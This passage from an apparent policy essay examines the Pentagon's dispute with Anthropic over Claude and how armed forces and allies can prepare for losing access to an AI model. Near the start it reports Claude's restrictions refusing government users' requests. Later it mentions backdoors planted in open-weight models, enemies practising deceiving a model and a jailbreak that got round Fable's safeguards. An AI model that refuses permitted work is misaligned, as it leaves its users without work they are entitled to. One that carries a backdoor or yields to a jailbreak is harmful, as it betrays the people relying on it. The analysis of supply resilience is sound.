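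The D.C. Circuit said in its ruling that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. These incidents look less alarming in the California record. The refusals that the California court describes happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem.

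The appeals court also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. According to the California record, an Anthropic executive had questioned this use in a conversation with a software vendor. Michael identified no attempt to stop it, and Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to the use. In Lin's account, Claude Gov did not fail during an operation in either episode.

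The department's case doesn't depend on sabotage, though. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer also filed an appeals court brief supporting the department. A commander can't rely on a tool when planning a campaign if the supplier, even an honest one, may object to its use partway through.

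This is a good reason to buy from someone else, but a weaker one to ban a company from the whole defence supply chain, since the department could have ended its own use of Claude through ordinary procurement, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. But the department also received Claude inside other contractors' products, and it told the California court that ordinary procurement rules didn't adequately cover this. Lin replied that the original memorandum never mentioned this problem, and that existing rules appeared to cover subcontractors.

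Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the appeals ruling. In passages quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, she wrote that a contractor must now "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". In her view, Congress wrote the law to deal with threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and it does not cover an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

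On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points, although Congress's words suggest that Congress had other threats in mind. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court acts, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' work for it.

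### Replacing a withdrawn model

The department had feared that its supplier would withdraw Claude during a war, but it was the department that withdrew Claude, during what the appeals court called "an active military conflict". On 5 March its chief information officer ordered all parts of the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 1 September. Judge Lin blocked the designation in her case on 26 March. But the appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, so removal could continue.

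Some civilian agencies gave their staff no time to switch from Claude to another model. The government's personnel office blocked Claude on the day of Trump's announcement, and the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models. An armed force that did the same would lose every function that depended on the model before it had tested a replacement.

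Finding all of those functions can be difficult. Trade associations told the California court that the government's actions had thrown workflows "into disarray", and that their members had no clear guidance on products that already included work done with Claude's help. It is easier to delete a model from a server than to decide whether the order also covers a program that Claude helped to write two years ago.

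Engineers have written the agent's instructions to suit the brigade's current model, and replacing it may also require them to retrain its adapters and rebuild the search index, even if the model's name appears in only one line of a settings file. The brigade should keep a list of these dependencies, and it can check the list by switching the model off for a day and seeing what stops.

Engineers can replace a model faster than its users can change their habits. Suppose the agent writes 100 summaries a day, 10 of them with a serious mistake. The staff have learned where to look and catch 8, so 2 get through. The replacement makes only 8 serious mistakes, but they are of a different kind and the staff catch half of them, so 4 get through.

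| | Mistakes a day | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, experienced staff | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| New model, first weeks | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| New model, experienced staff | 8 | 6.4 | 1.6 |

The new model is better, but at first the staff miss twice as many mistakes. If they need a month to learn the new model's weaknesses, the brigade could act on up to 60 more faulty summaries than with the old model. Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon official, predicted this problem when the department began to remove Claude.

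A long deadline helps only if units use the time well. The brigade could spend the first month testing the replacement and the second running it alongside the old model without using its outputs. It could then move one team at a time, starting with the least dangerous work, and finish early. If it waits until day 170, it will have only ten days to make the change. Hegseth's 30-day target for adopting new commercial models could make it easier to find a substitute, but it won't help staff learn the new model faster.

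### Which remedies would help

An armed force can prepare for the loss of a model in several ways. Each protects against some of the four powers, and few help if the force's own government bans the model.

| Remedy | The maker disables the model | The maker trains in a refusal | The maker ends supply | The force's own government bans the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second supplier | Helps | Helps if the second model doesn't refuse too | Helps | Helps unless the ban covers both |
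| Weights held in escrow | Helps once released | No help | Keeps the old version | No help |
| Contract rights | Discourages it | Helps if the maker must disclose refusals | Gives time to move | No help |
| An open-weight model on own hardware | Prevents it | Helps if engineers can retrain it | Keeps the old version | No help |

The department already had alternatives to Claude. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes how OpenAI stepped in and how Elon Musk's xAI made a deal to put its Grok model on classified systems. It also suggests that Claude was so deeply embedded in government systems that the administration would struggle to remove it. So even with a second supplier under contract, the brigade has to install the second model, test it and let the staff practise with it before it can count as a spare.

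Two suppliers can also fail together. Suppose each has a 5% chance of becoming unavailable in a given year. If the causes were unrelated, the chance of losing both would be 0.25%. But if 2 of those 5 percentage points come from something that would affect both, such as damage to a shared cloud provider, the chance is about 2.1%. Suppliers may also have similar rules. OpenAI, too, had ruled out fully autonomous weapons, so switching to it might not have removed that restriction.

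**Escrow.** In escrow, an independent company stores a copy of the model's weights and releases it to the customer under agreed conditions, such as the maker's bankruptcy or refusal to supply. The deposit should include the software and settings needed to run the model, and someone should run it periodically to check that it works. The largest models need a data centre, so a brigade with one truck couldn't use them even if it received the weights.

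Escrow would have done little for the department in this dispute. The department already had working copies of Claude that Anthropic couldn't switch off, and a stored copy would contain the same trained refusals. If the two sides disagreed about whether the conditions for release had been met, the escrow company might also wait for a court to decide, and the appeals court took almost seven months to rule on Anthropic's designation.

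A contract could let the customer keep using an approved version for, say, a year after supply ends. It could also prohibit remote shutdown and licence checks, and require the maker to list the kinds of request it has trained the model to refuse. Engineers could then test those cases first rather than rely on finding them by chance.

Any exceptions to usage restrictions should be settled before they are needed. Michael said that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two restrictions. If his account is right, the arrangement would not have worked for a brigade that had lost its link for 72 hours, even if Anthropic always said yes, because the brigade could not have made the call.

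The department's preferred clause, "any lawful use", removes contractual restrictions but doesn't change what a model will do. The department told the California court that it feared Anthropic could secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. If a customer distrusts its supplier that much, better contract wording won't resolve that distrust, and the customer should probably choose another supplier.

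The maker of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. Discussing a proposal to require kill switches, thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2* points out that such models "cannot have a kill switch". Engineers can retrain them to remove unwanted refusals, but the new version needs testing. The maker may still have planted a backdoor, and an enemy can download the same weights and practise deceiving the model. A licence may also restrict military use, but, as with Claude Gov, the maker would have no technical way to enforce it.

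The brigade already needs a small model on its edge node in case its link fails. If that model is open-weight and from a different maker than the main model, it also gives the brigade some protection if the main model is withdrawn. The small model would probably perform worse, so the staff should decide in advance which tasks it is good enough for. For a small unit, this looks like the best value of the four remedies, while a defence ministry could reasonably pay for all of them.

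### An ally that depends on another country's model

An ally has to consider that the maker's government, as well as the maker, may withdraw a model. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a model it hosts itself. Three days later the US government used its export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals from using it. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI*, writes that the company couldn't tell Americans from foreigners, so it shut off access for everyone. According to Krikorian, in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, the order also covered a second model, Mythos 5, and applied to some of Anthropic's own employees.

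*AI #173* reports that the government's stated reason was a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. The order had nothing to do with any ally's behaviour. The shutdown was temporary, but an allied headquarters that relied on either model through Anthropic's servers would have lost it on a Friday evening, even if its network was working. The headquarters would have had no contract with the government that gave the order.

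Poland's planned contract for Maven keeps the data under Polish control, but a country can hold all its own data and still lose the model that interprets them. If an ally runs the weights on its own hardware, an export order can't disable the copy it already has, though the order may block new versions, spare parts and help from the maker's engineers.

The country that supplies the model may refuse to hand over the weights, because an ally that has them gains security by taking away the supplier's power to change or withdraw the model. A promise in the maker's contract isn't enough to protect the ally, because the maker has to obey its own government. The two governments would need an agreement on how much notice the ally gets and whether it may keep using the installed version.

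An American ban can also affect allies that want to keep a model. The department prohibits contractors from using Claude in their work for it, so a contractor that maintains a shared coalition tool for the department might have to remove Claude from the tool. The allies would then have to retrain their staff on the US government's timetable.

Few countries could build a substitute for the best foreign models, so refusing to use them would leave most countries' forces with worse tools. A sensible compromise is to decide for each function whether to use one. An ally could use a foreign-hosted model for work that can wait a week, such as drafting supply reports. For warnings, maps and anything else it needs in the first 72 hours of a crisis, it should have a model that it can run, test and restore without another country's permission, even if that model is less capable.
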